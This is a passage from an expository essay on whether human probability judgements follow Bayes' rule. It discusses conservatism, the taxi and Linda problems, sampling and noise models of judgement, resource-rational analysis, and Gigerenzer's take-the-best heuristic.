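Both weights are well below 1, and paying people does not bring them close to it. The weight c also depends heavily on the task, falling as samples get larger and as the two bags become more different. Benjamin therefore uses c and d only to describe the errors and does not treat them as fixed properties of the mind.

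The table also shows how unusual the taxi problem is. The witness's report is a single piece of evidence, so the one-draw values apply. With c = 0.70 and d = 0.60, the equation gives 48 per cent, and with the values from paid experiments it gives 61 per cent. The typical answer of 80 per cent is well above both. People use base rates better when they can see a bag and a draw than when they read a story, which fits the idea that many readers of the story consider the base rate irrelevant.

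When evidence arrives in stages, a low d also makes older evidence count for less, because the person under-uses the old posterior at each update. If d is 0.6, the second most recent piece of evidence counts for 0.6 as much as the latest, and the one before that for 0.36. For a Bayesian, the order makes no difference. The fading average that described the mice's expectations also gave older evidence less weight. That was fairly sensible when the odds kept changing, but the mix of chips in a bag doesn't change between draws.

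### Weak and strong signals

Outside the laboratory, people often seem to react too much to new evidence. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) notes that under-reaction dominates in experiments on inference, but over-reaction dominates in surveys where people forecast economic and financial figures. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) argues that much of the difference comes from the strength of the evidence. Earlier experiments had rarely used weak evidence. In the comparable single-draw studies that Benjamin reviewed, the majority colour always made up at least 60 per cent of a bag.

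Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people online and, in each of twelve rounds, showed each person one card from one of two equally probable decks. The participant then stated the probability that it came from each deck. In most rounds the decks were mirror images, one with mostly spades and the other with mostly diamonds, and the majority suit made up anything from 50.5 to 95 per cent of the deck. Participants could easily tell which deck a spade favoured, but the deck sizes, 337 or 1,665 cards, made it hard to work out by how much.

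People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as informative. The error changed direction where the majority suit made up about 64 per cent of the deck. If S is the true strength of a card, measured as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the perceived strength was on average close to

0.88 × S^0.76

By this formula, people answer about 88 per cent when a card warrants a probability of 95 per cent, and about 53 per cent when it warrants 52. The second error is tiny, but someone who receives weak news every day will make it daily. A dislike of saying "50 per cent" does not explain this error, because 96 per cent of people gave that answer when the two decks were identical.

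A second experiment with another 500 people varied the base rate by using two, three or four decks, and found the same pattern. The average weight on the base rate was about 0.98, much higher than in Benjamin's meta-analysis. This may be because the base rate was easy to grasp, since people only had to count the decks. Another possible reason is that 0.98 is an average across weak and strong cards. People used the base rate properly when the card was weak evidence, but neglected it somewhat when the card was strong evidence.

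In the third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after a shot. The benchmark was a calculator based on past games. The fans treated a shot in the first quarter as about 1.6 times as informative as it was, and a shot in the last quarter as less than two thirds as informative as it was.

Augenblick and colleagues also studied betting on some 260,000 sporting events and about 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the right probabilities in these markets, so they tested for a property of Bayesian beliefs. If p is the probability of an outcome, the squared changes in p must on average add up to the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. Someone who goes straight from 50 per cent to certainty moves by 0.5² = 0.25 and removes 0.25 of uncertainty. Someone who goes from 50 to 60 per cent and back has moved without reducing uncertainty,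 and if that happens often the beliefs are too volatile. Prices moved too much when the result was far off and news was weak. Close to the end they moved too little or about the right amount. This evidence is less direct than the experiments, because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, and base-rate neglect can produce excess movement too.

The explanation that Augenblick and colleagues offer is that people know which way to move but have only a rough idea of how far, so they shade their estimate towards a typical strength. A Bayesian with a noisy estimate would do the same. In that case the exponent in the formula would be

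σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_e²)

where σ_S² is the variance of strengths that the person expects and σ_e² is the variance of the noise, both on a logarithmic scale. This is the weighting rule for sight and touch again, with an expectation in place of one of the senses. An exponent of 0.76 means that the noise has about a third of the variance of the strengths themselves. The effect was indeed larger in people whose answers were more erratic and in earlier rounds, when people had less practice.

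A defender of the Bayesian brain can use this to explain both over-reaction and under-reaction. But it is not evidence for Bayes' rule in particular, because Augenblick and colleagues prove that any rule that moves part of the way from a typical strength towards a reasonable but noisy estimate will produce the pattern. Other recent models put more emphasis on attention. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people start from the strength they expect from experience and adjust only for the features they notice. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) add that people simplify the situation before they process it, and predict over-reaction in complex settings.

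Several weak signals together can also have too little effect. Augenblick and colleagues found that people react less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength. Piccione and Rubinstein's *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* describes how people miss that two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence. Someone who averaged the first two creaks on the stairs would have left the probability of an intruder at 7.5 per cent, when it should have risen to 39 per cent.

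### Counting cases

The main objection to the taxi problem is that it presents the information in an unnatural form. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued in 1995 that people reason much better with natural frequencies, the counts someone would collect by meeting cases one after another. In the percentage version of one of their problems, 1 per cent of people have a disease, a test detects 80 per cent of them, and it wrongly gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of the rest. In the natural frequency version, 10 people in 1,000 have the disease and 8 of them test positive, along with 95 of the 990 who do not have it. So 8 of the 103 people who test positive have the disease, or just under 8 per cent.

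The taxi problem becomes almost as easy when stated in counts. Of 100 cabs, 15 are blue, and the witness would call 12 of them blue. The other 85 are green, and he would call 17 of those blue. Of the 29 cabs he would call blue, 12 are actually blue. The counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to include it, and the only step left is to divide 12 by 29.

*The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* describes the natural frequency hypothesis, which holds that the human mind is tuned to counts of cases and not to percentages. If so, people's errors would show only that psychologists had supplied the numbers in a form that the mind's Bayesian machinery could not use. Two findings make it at least as plausible that counts help by making the arithmetic easier. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 students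 and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers. A capacity that everyone shares should not depend so much on numeracy. And in *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people did better when they could handle the information as a pack of cards, even when it was expressed as the probability of a single event.

Even when a problem is stated in natural frequencies, most people get it wrong. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, pooled twenty years of research and confirmed that natural frequencies improve performance. In their full analysis, published in 2017, the average success rate rose from about 4 per cent with probabilities to about 24 per cent with natural frequencies.

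### Word problems and unconscious inference

Someone who reads the taxi problem must decide which numbers matter, combine them and state a percentage. The people who judged a ridge by sight and touch did none of this, which fits Rescorla's point that a person's visual system may follow Bayes' rule even when the person does not. The mice, whose task had much the same structure as the taxi problem, made fairly good use of a base rate learned by experience. People can also draw sound inferences from experience but fail when the same information comes as a written problem.

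So the taxi problem is strong evidence against the claim that people's stated judgements look Bayesian, but weak evidence about perception. Defenders of the Bayesian hypothesis can't consistently dismiss all deliberate judgement, though, because many of the best-known Bayesian models concern categorisation and causal learning. If success in such tasks supports the hypothesis, failure in similar ones should count against it. The distinction between problems described in words and learning from experience is also less sharp than this defence requires. The basketball fans had to put their beliefs into numbers too, but they could draw on years of watching games and still misjudged the strength of the evidence in the same way as people who read about decks of cards.

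Edwards and his colleagues tried to find out where the error arises. They asked people to estimate the likelihoods themselves, such as how probable a reconnaissance report would be if war were coming, and then to update on such reports. People updated less than Bayes' rule required given their own estimates. They may have combined the numbers badly, but Benjamin points out that the estimates themselves may be noisy, and that the experimenters assumed the reports were independent when the participants may not have. Either problem would make the benchmark wrong. Such noise, or approximating the posterior from a few samples, could produce conservatism even in a brain that aims to follow Bayes' rule.

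Researchers could test this by giving the same people a word problem and a perceptual task with matching base rates and evidence, and estimating the weights c and d in each. If a common source of noise were responsible, the people who under-reacted most to strong evidence in one task should also do so in the other. If people's weights in the two tasks were unrelated, we could learn little from errors in word problems about how the brain interprets what it sees.

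## The Linda problem: can errors come from sampling?

The taxi problem leaves some room to argue about which prior and likelihoods to use. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied an error that no choice of prior can justify. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

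Of these students, 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If T means that Linda is a bank teller and F that she is an active feminist, then

P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F) ≥ P(T and F)

because no probability is below zero. Judging a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Bayes' rule presupposes the rule that this breaks, so Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people who break it cannot be expected to follow Bayes' rule either.

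Tversky and Kahneman had started with a subtler test that asked people to rank eight statements by probability. The statements were about Linda, or about a dull man named Bill who was good at mathematics. In 88 per cent of cases people ranked the conjunction above its less likely part. Doctoral students in decision science made the error about as often as undergraduates with no training in statistics. Physicians made it too, judging that a patient with a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have both shortness of breath and partial paralysis than to have partial paralysis. A separate group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and the average ranks for resemblance and probability correlated at 0.98. This is the representativeness heuristic again. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

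### Did people misread the question?

People who see "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might take it to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case judging "feminist bank teller" more likely is not a fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling out this reading.

| Version of the Linda problem | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
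| Rate "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" against the conjunction | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 56% |
| Rate both statements, graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

They also asked 62 physicians whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said no. *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) reviews later attempts to remove the ambiguity and reports that the fallacy still occurred in most of them, often at a lower rate.

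Asking people to count cases reduces errors more than rewording does, as it does with the taxi problem. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher for 65 per cent of students. That share fell to 25 per cent when students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11 per cent when they also had to estimate how many were over 55. Misreading probably explains some of the errors in the Linda problem, but it leaves a large share unexplained.

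### A few samples and a cautious adjustment

Perhaps people have a mental model of Linda that obeys the laws of probability, but can't calculate probabilities from it directly, so they can only remember or imagine a few cases and count. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) develops this idea into a model of how people judge probabilities.

Their example is a coconut shy, the fairground game of knocking a coconut off a stick with a ball. Someone who remembers a single throw, which succeeded, should not conclude that success is certain. It would be better to treat the remembered throw as evidence about an unknown probability and to combine it with a prior. If S of N samples contain the event, the model's estimate is

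(S + β) / (N + 2β)

This is the mean of the posterior when the prior is a symmetric beta distribution, one of a standard family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. The prior has the same effect as adding β imaginary cases in which the event happened and β in which it did not. With β = 1 the prior is flat, and one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. The adjustment moves the estimate towards 0.5 and has less effect as N grows.

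Suppose someone's mental model gives Linda a probability of 0.05 of being a bank teller and 0.04 of being a feminist bank teller. With β = 1 and ten samples, S averages 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the estimate for "bank teller" averages 1.5/12 = 0.125. The person must check two things in every imagined case to judge a conjunction, so Zhu and colleagues allow for fewer samples in the same time. With five samples, S averages 0.2 and the estimate for "feminist bank teller" averages 1.2/7 = 0.171. On average, the person therefore judges the conjunction more probable than "bank teller" alone, although their mental model ranks the two correctly. With ten samples, the estimate for the conjunction would have averaged 0.117, which is below the 0.125 for "bank teller".

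The same model explains conservatism, at least in direct estimates of probability, because it moves any estimate from a small sample away from 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cautious estimates are more accurate on average than the raw proportions in small samples, so conservatism is not really a bias.

### Misreading samples

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already proposed a simpler account, which they set out in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) and later papers. In their model people do use the raw proportion, but they misread each sample with probability d, so that some successes count as failures and some failures as successes. The average estimate is then

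(1 − 2d) × P + d

With d = β/(N + 2β), the noise model gives exactly the same averages as the Bayesian sampler. In the Linda example, d is 1/12 for "bank teller" and 1/7 for the conjunction. The noise model therefore needs more misreading for conjunctions, just as the sampler needs fewer samples for them.

Costello and Watts found a clever way to look behind the noise. For any two events, the probabilities must satisfy

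P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If every estimate is too high or too low in the way the formula describes, the two added errors and the two subtracted errors cancel. In experiments that asked about the weather, the sums calculated from people's estimates averaged close to zero. The errors should not cancel in sums with more positive than negative terms. For example, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) should also be zero, but the noise would leave a surplus of d. When sums like this were calculated from people's estimates, they deviated from zero in the predicted direction.

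This is the best evidence against the view of Tversky and Kahneman, who doubted that people hold a coherent system of beliefs that error merely disturbs. If they were right, it would be odd for the incoherence to disappear in exactly the sums where noise should cancel. *Surprisingly Rational* warns that such results do not show that people use Bayes' theorem, which is more complicated than the sums tested there. Costello and Watts later tested conditional probabilities and found that people's answers came close to satisfying P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A), which is Bayes' theorem rearranged.

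### Noise or a prior?

The two models differ over conditional probabilities. Under the noise model, people judge how likely frost is on an icy day by sampling days in general, counting the icy days and the days that are both icy and frosty, with some misreading, and dividing the second count by the first. Under the Bayesian sampler, they imagine only icy days. The predictions differ most for closely related events, so Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about "icy" and "frosty" weather, which is rare, and "normal" and "typical" weather, which is common. Four sums that should be zero under the noise model were positive for the rare pair, and three of the four were negative for the common pair, as the sampler predicted. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the models to each student's average answers, the sampler fitted best for 40 students and the noise model for 18. But when they fitted individual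 answers instead, the result depended on how many samples they allowed.

Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, found a sharper test in how much people's answers vary when they face the same question again. Take an event that never happens in someone's mental model. Under the noise model the person sometimes misreads a sample, so the estimates are above zero and vary. Under the Bayesian sampler the person never finds a case and always gives the same answer, β/(N + 2β), which is above zero but does not vary. In general,

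variance = m(1 − m)/N − d(1 − d)/N

where m is a person's average answer to the question and the last term appears only if the Bayesian sampler is right. Sundh and colleagues found that term in all four of the experiments they analysed. The fits implied about three to seven samples per judgement and a β between 0.24 and 0.35. Zhu and colleagues had earlier estimated a β of 0.27 from how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance", so here is a prior with some independent support.

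The question is still open. *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* (Powell, 2023) reanalysed the data of Zhu and colleagues, allowing for most people's habit of rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 per cent, and found that the best account combined the two models. In that account, people misread samples, as Costello and Watts proposed, but imagine only the relevant cases when they judge a conditional probability.

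Both models also assume that the underlying probabilities obey the usual laws. Huang and colleagues' model allows departures from those laws. It uses the mathematics of quantum theory, but not its physics, so that answering one question can change the answer to the next. Huang and Busemeyer compared the three models and found that the quantum model did better than the noise model and the Bayesian sampler, although it also had limitations.

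### How well does sampling explain Linda?

Suppose that β is 0.3 and that the sampler draws six samples for "bank teller" and three for the conjunction. These values are close to those that Sundh and colleagues estimated, and they give average judgements of 0.091 for "bank teller" and 0.117 for the conjunction. A person who judged each statement once, with fresh samples, would rate the conjunction as more probable about 77 per cent of the time, not far from the 85 per cent that Tversky and Kahneman observed.

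Most of those errors happen because the person imagines no case of either kind, and the adjustment is larger for the smaller sample. Linda's personality plays no part in this, so the same should happen with any rare event. If one woman in 100 is a bank teller and one in 500 is a feminist bank teller, the conjunction comes out higher 94 per cent of the time with the same settings. Yet almost everyone ranked the statements correctly when they weren't given the sketch of Linda. A defender of the sampling account could say that people notice the logical relation when no vivid description distracts them, and stop sampling. Zhu and colleagues do allow that people sometimes reason their way to an answer instead of sampling. But then resemblance, rather than sampling, explains when the fallacy appears.

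Two other findings are hard to explain by sampling. On a scale from 1 to 9, students gave the feminist bank teller an average of 5.6 and the bank teller 3.5. The adjustment pulls estimates towards the middle but not past it, so it can't easily lift a conjunction above 5 when one of its parts is below 5. This is only suggestive, because the ratings were not probabilities. The second finding is that errors are more common when people compare the two statements side by side than when they estimate each separately. People making the comparison could use one set of imagined Lindas for both statements, and then the error would be impossible. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only the tallies and sample again for each statement, and perhaps sample more when they have to give a number.

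There is a deeper problem with the prior. T and F have four combinations, and a consistent prior must share out its imaginary cases among all four. If each combination gets half a case, "bank teller" has one case for and one against, as it does when β = 1. The conjunction has half a case for and one and a half against. In the original example the averages become

bank teller: (0.5 + 1)/12 = 0.125

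feminist bank teller: (0.2 + 0.5)/7 = 0.100

The average estimates are now in the right order, even with only five samples for the conjunction. So in this model, small samples produce the fallacy only when combined with a prior that contradicts itself by treating "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" alike. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency. They suggest that real questions are often too vague for people to tell a simple event from a conjunction (for example, a question about a coconut may not specify whether it must stay in one piece), so it is easier to use one prior for everything. That is a reasonable guess about human psychology, but it makes a supposedly Bayesian explanation of the fallacy depend on a prior that a consistent Bayesian would not use.

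### Everyday predictions

Sampling can only give good judgements if the mental model is accurate. The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum provided some of the best-known evidence that it often is. In 2006 they asked people questions such as how much a film will make in total if it has made a certain amount so far, or how long a man of a given age will live.

Let t be the amount so far and T the total. If the question could come at any point in the film's run with equal probability, the likelihood of t is 1/T for any total of at least t. The right prediction then depends on the prior. A few films make far more than the rest, so their takings roughly follow a power law, in which the prior probability of T is proportional to T^(−γ). The posterior is proportional to T^(−γ−1), and its midpoint is

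2^(1/γ) × t

With γ = 1.5, the best guess is about 1.6 times the takings so far. Lifespans need a different rule, because they cluster around an average. An 18-year-old will probably reach an age near that average, while a 96-year-old man probably has only a few years left.

The median answers followed these different patterns closely for most of the quantities. People had apparently learned the shape of each distribution as well as its average. When they went wrong, as with the reigns of the pharaohs, they seemed to reason sensibly from the wrong prior.

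The medians, however, came from groups, and a group's median can look Bayesian even if none of its members reasons that way. In 2008, Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei simulated people who each knew only two cases and applied a simple rule to them. They showed that these simulated people could produce a similar group pattern. Individual answers also varied about as much as the simulation would predict.

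In 2009 Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish replied with an experiment in which each person's prediction determined the next question that person saw. Over many rounds, the answers should drift towards what the person believes about the quantity. The results were inconsistent with the idea that people store only about two cases. But people could still know a great deal and consult only a little of it each time, as the sampling models propose.

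### Hypotheses one at a time

The Bayesian sampler assumes independent samples, but people's thoughts depend on the ones that came before. Someone listing animals tends to name several pets and then several farm animals. In 2017, Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman modeled this dependence by having a person generate hypotheses one at a time, starting each one from the previous one.

The method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of statistical sampling techniques. A person holds one hypothesis, thinks of a neighbouring one, and scores each by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. The person moves to the new hypothesis if it scores higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old. The estimated probability of a hypothesis is the share of steps spent on it. Because the method uses only ratios of scores, the person doesn't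 have to calculate P(E), which would require adding up the scores of every hypothesis.

For the woman who hears a creak on the stairs, an intruder scores 0.008 and the cat 0.099. From "intruder" she always moves to "cat", and from "cat" she moves to "intruder" about 8 per cent of the time. In the long run she spends 7.5 per cent of her steps on the intruder, which is the posterior probability. But if she stops after four steps, her average estimate for the intruder is 6 per cent when she starts from the cat and 29 per cent when she starts from the intruder.

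The model of Dasgupta and colleagues explains an effect that the simple Bayesian sampler cannot. Asking about death from "heart attack, cancer or other natural causes" is logically the same as asking about death from natural causes, but people give a higher probability when the question names likely examples and a lower one when it names unlikely examples. In the model, the search for hypotheses starts from the examples named. Likely examples lead to other likely ones, while a short search that starts from unlikely examples may never reach the likely ones. The model can therefore explain why people fail to think of a hypothesis that they would accept if someone suggested it, but it still searches only among hypotheses that the learner can represent.

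*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a later model, combines this kind of search with a prior over responses. It uses the same process to explain choices, confidence and response times as well as probability judgments. Explaining all of these with one set of samples leaves the model less freedom to fit any one of them.

### The cost of thinking

If a few samples lead to errors, why not take more? Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Griffiths set out in a 2020 review, answers that thinking has a cost. The researcher first asks what problem the mind is solving, then specifies which procedures it could run and what each would cost in time or effort. The prediction is that people use the procedure that maximises

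expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the computation

The researcher compares this with behaviour and revises the assumptions about procedures and costs if it fails.

Suppose that one of two buttons pays out 70 per cent of the time and the other pays out the rest of the time. Always pressing the better button wins 70 per cent of the time. Someone who imagines one outcome, or sample, and presses the matching button wins 58 per cent of the time, and someone who imagines three and goes with the majority wins about 61 per cent. If the only drawback of sampling is the time it takes, one sample earns more per minute than three unless the rest of each decision takes over 33 times as long as a sample. Experiments have long shown that many people press each button about as often as it pays out, which is what single samples would produce. Edward Vul and colleagues made the general case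 for deciding from few samples in their 2014 paper *One and Done?*.

Recent work extends the approach from how much people think to what they think about. In 2022 Mark Ho and colleagues had people plan routes through mazes and then tested their memory of the obstacles. People were more aware of the obstacles that a planner would include in its picture of the maze if it balanced keeping that picture simple against finding a good route. This is a stricter test than fitting the number of samples, because the model predicted which details people would leave out.

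The analysis also predicts that people should think more when more is at stake. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which larger rewards led people to choose the better button more often. Tversky and Kahneman found no such improvement when students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. Red-green-red-red-red must appear whenever green-red-green-red-red-red does, yet 65 per cent chose the longer sequence when the money was real, against 62 per cent when the bet was hypothetical. Zhu and colleagues can answer that people may reason about dice without sampling, but anyone who explains errors by the effort of thinking still has to explain why the chance to win $25 did not reduce them.

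### What counts as approximating Bayes?

The philosopher Arnon Levy doubts that any of this makes people rational in the Bayesian sense. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, Levy (2023) points out that Bayesian philosophers demand exact conformity to the rules, whereas the models in cognitive science rely on approximations that permit the classic fallacies. For example, a leading theory holds that people judge whether a tower of toy bricks will fall by running a few noisy simulations, perhaps three to seven. In 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found a conjunction fallacy in these judgments. People judged it more probable that a tower would fall and the red bricks would land in front of the blue ones than that the tower would fall. Supporters of the theory replied that people simulate only part of the scene. Levy says that may be true, but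 the judgment is still a fallacy even if it has a good explanation.

Levy also objects to calling such processes approximations. The word usually applies when someone deliberately accepts a less accurate answer to save effort, or when a method comes close to the right answer under known conditions. People judging a tower are not deliberately approximating, and a handful of samples is not enough to come close. Zhu and colleagues mention Jacob Bernoulli's calculation that estimating a probability to within 0.02 with practical certainty takes more than 25,000 samples. With five samples and a true probability of 0.5, the raw proportion has a standard deviation of 0.22. Engineers use sampling as an approximation because they can run it for long enough, but a mind that runs the same procedure for three steps is not necessarily approximating the same thing.

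Levy thinks resource-rational analysis does not remove this objection, because it changes the question. Epistemic rationality concerns whether a belief fits the evidence, while instrumental rationality, the choice of means to ends, concerns whether forming a better belief was worth the effort. A person can be right to stop thinking and still hold an incoherent belief. This seems correct, but it weakens the claim that people are rational more than it weakens the Bayesian brain hypothesis. The hypothesis describes how the brain works, and a brain could perform approximate inference badly.

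The word "approximate" matters more because it is part of the hypothesis itself. In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) considers three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each. If none works, it is harder to justify the usual method of starting from the ideal solution and looking for a process that approximates it.

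A defender could answer that a process approximates Bayesian inference if it would converge on the posterior given more time, and if the way it falls short predicts people's errors. This standard is weaker than requiring answers close to the posterior, but it still excludes some processes. Dasgupta and colleagues' search process meets the first condition, and so does the Bayesian sampler, because its adjustment fades as samples accumulate. The noise model fails it, because if people misread one sample in twelve, their estimates for an event with a probability of 0.05 will average 0.125 however long they think. So if Powell is right that misread samples cause the bias, more time would make people's judgements steadier but no more coherent.

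## Choosing the larger city: rules that ignore information

Sampling models attribute people's errors to a Bayesian calculation that stops too early. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubts that people are attempting such a calculation. He argues that they often use heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information, and that these rules can be as accurate as methods that use all of it. If he is right, whether people follow Bayes' rule is a poor test of their judgement.

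### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied a simple question: which of two German cities has more inhabitants? Someone who doesn't know can use cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. To find a cue's validity, take all the pairs in which only one city has the feature and work out how often that city is the larger. For football teams the answer is 87 per cent. The rule that Gigerenzer and Goldstein call take-the-best works as follows:

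1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, recall what you know about them on the most valid cue.
3. If you know that one city has the feature and do not know that the other has it, choose the first city and stop.
4. Otherwise, move to the next most valid cue and repeat step 3. If you run out of cues, guess.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein list nine cues. The table shows the four that distinguish Dortmund from Düsseldorf, and one that doesn't.

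| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has hosted an exposition | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Team in the top football league | 0.87 | yes | no |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | yes | no |

Both cities have hosted an exposition, so a person using take-the-best moves on to the football cue, chooses Dortmund and considers no further cues. The choice is correct, because Dortmund has 599,055 inhabitants and the other city has 575,794.

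A rule that adds up the validities of each city's features, leaving out those they share, gives Dortmund 0.87 + 0.56 = 1.43 and Düsseldorf 0.77 + 0.75 = 1.52, so it wrongly chooses Düsseldorf. A Bayesian who starts with even odds and treats the cues as independent would make the same choice. Each cue with validity v multiplies the odds in favour of the city that has it by v/(1 − v). Dortmund's cues multiply its odds by 6.7 × 1.3, or about 8.5, and Düsseldorf's multiply its odds by 3.3 × 3, or about 10, so the posterior probability that Düsseldorf is larger is 54 per cent.

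### The contest between rules

Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared several methods on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who recognised anything from none to all of the cities and knew anything from none to all of the facts about them. Averaged over these states of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding up validities also scored 65.8 per cent, and multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights, scored 65.7. Tallying, which counts the features in favour of each city and ignores validity, scored 65.6. Take-the-best used an average of only 5.9 pieces of information out of a possible 20.

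The simulated people sometimes did better when they knew less. Suppose someone recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs, this person recognises exactly one city, and choosing it is right 80 per cent of the time (a figure that Gigerenzer and Goldstein took from a survey of 26 Chicago students). In the other pairs the person guesses, so the overall score is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 per cent. Someone who recognises every city but knows nothing else can only guess, and scores 50. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect, and use the same term when a rule that ignores information beats one that uses it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report an example with real students, in which Americans were slightly better at comparing German cities than American ones, and Germans were better at comparing American cities than German ones.

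The contest is weaker evidence than it looks. Every rule scores 50 per cent when a person recognises no cities, so averaging over all states of knowledge brings the scores closer together. More importantly, the contest tested regression on the same cities used to set its weights, so it didn't test prediction.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested how well each rule predicted new cases in 20 real data sets, on subjects from house prices to how long mammals sleep. They fitted each rule to half the cases and tested it on the rest.

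| Rule | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the best of the three at fitting old cases and the worst at predicting new ones.

### Why ignoring cues can improve prediction

A prediction can go wrong because the method makes false assumptions, which statisticians call bias, or because the method picks up accidents of the particular sample, which they call variance. The expected squared error is

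bias² + variance + noise that no method can remove

Suppose that the best weight for a cue is 0.6 and that a simple rule fixes it at 0.5. The rule has a bias of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared error however many cases there are. An estimate of the weight from n cases may have no bias, but it will vary from sample to sample, say with variance 1/n. With 20 cases the variance is 0.05, so the fixed weight is much better, but with 200 cases it is 0.005 and the estimate is better.

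Regression has to estimate a weight for every cue while allowing for how the cues overlap. Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues, so there is less to get wrong. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed the house-price data, which describe 22 houses by ten cues. Take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 comparisons between houses but lost when they learned from 100, so this less-is-more effect depends on having little data.

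### Do people use the rule?

Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed for the sake of argument that people use take-the-best, and asked only how well it would work. They had some evidence for its first step. In an earlier experiment, people chose the city they recognised in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, even after learning facts that suggested the other city was larger.

The evidence for the whole rule is more mixed. In 2000 Arndt Bröder reported four experiments with 210 participants. The first ruled out the idea that everyone uses take-the-best. Bröder classified up to 28 per cent of participants as users in the second experiment and 53 per cent in the third, and found in the fourth that more people used it when they had to pay for information. In 2003 Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks checked which cues people looked up, when they stopped searching and what they chose. Only a third followed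 take-the-best in all three respects, and many went on buying information after they had found a cue that separated the options.

Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto showed in 2006 that people also adapt to feedback, moving towards whichever strategy works better, take-the-best or weighing all the cues. Take-the-best therefore seems to be one of several strategies, which people use more when information is expensive, as resource-rational analysis would predict.

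### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues argue that heuristics succeed because they act like strong priors. Take a choice between two options, and let x_i be +1 if cue i favours the first, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. A linear rule chooses by the sign of the sum of w_i × x_i, where w_i is the weight of cue i. In the first of their two models, the learner knows which way each cue points but not how much it matters. The prior for each weight is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, with width η. If we write each weight as w_i = η × u_i, the posterior is

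p(u | data) ∝ p(data | ηu) × exp(−Σu_i²/2), with every u_i ≥ 0

As η shrinks towards zero, p(data | ηu) approaches p(data | 0), which is the same for every u, so the data no longer have influence. Each u_i then has the same mean, √(2/π) or about 0.8, and every cue gets equal weight. The weights are tiny, but only the sign of the sum matters, so the rule is tallying. As η grows, the data have more influence, and the model approaches ordinary regression with the directions of the cues fixed.

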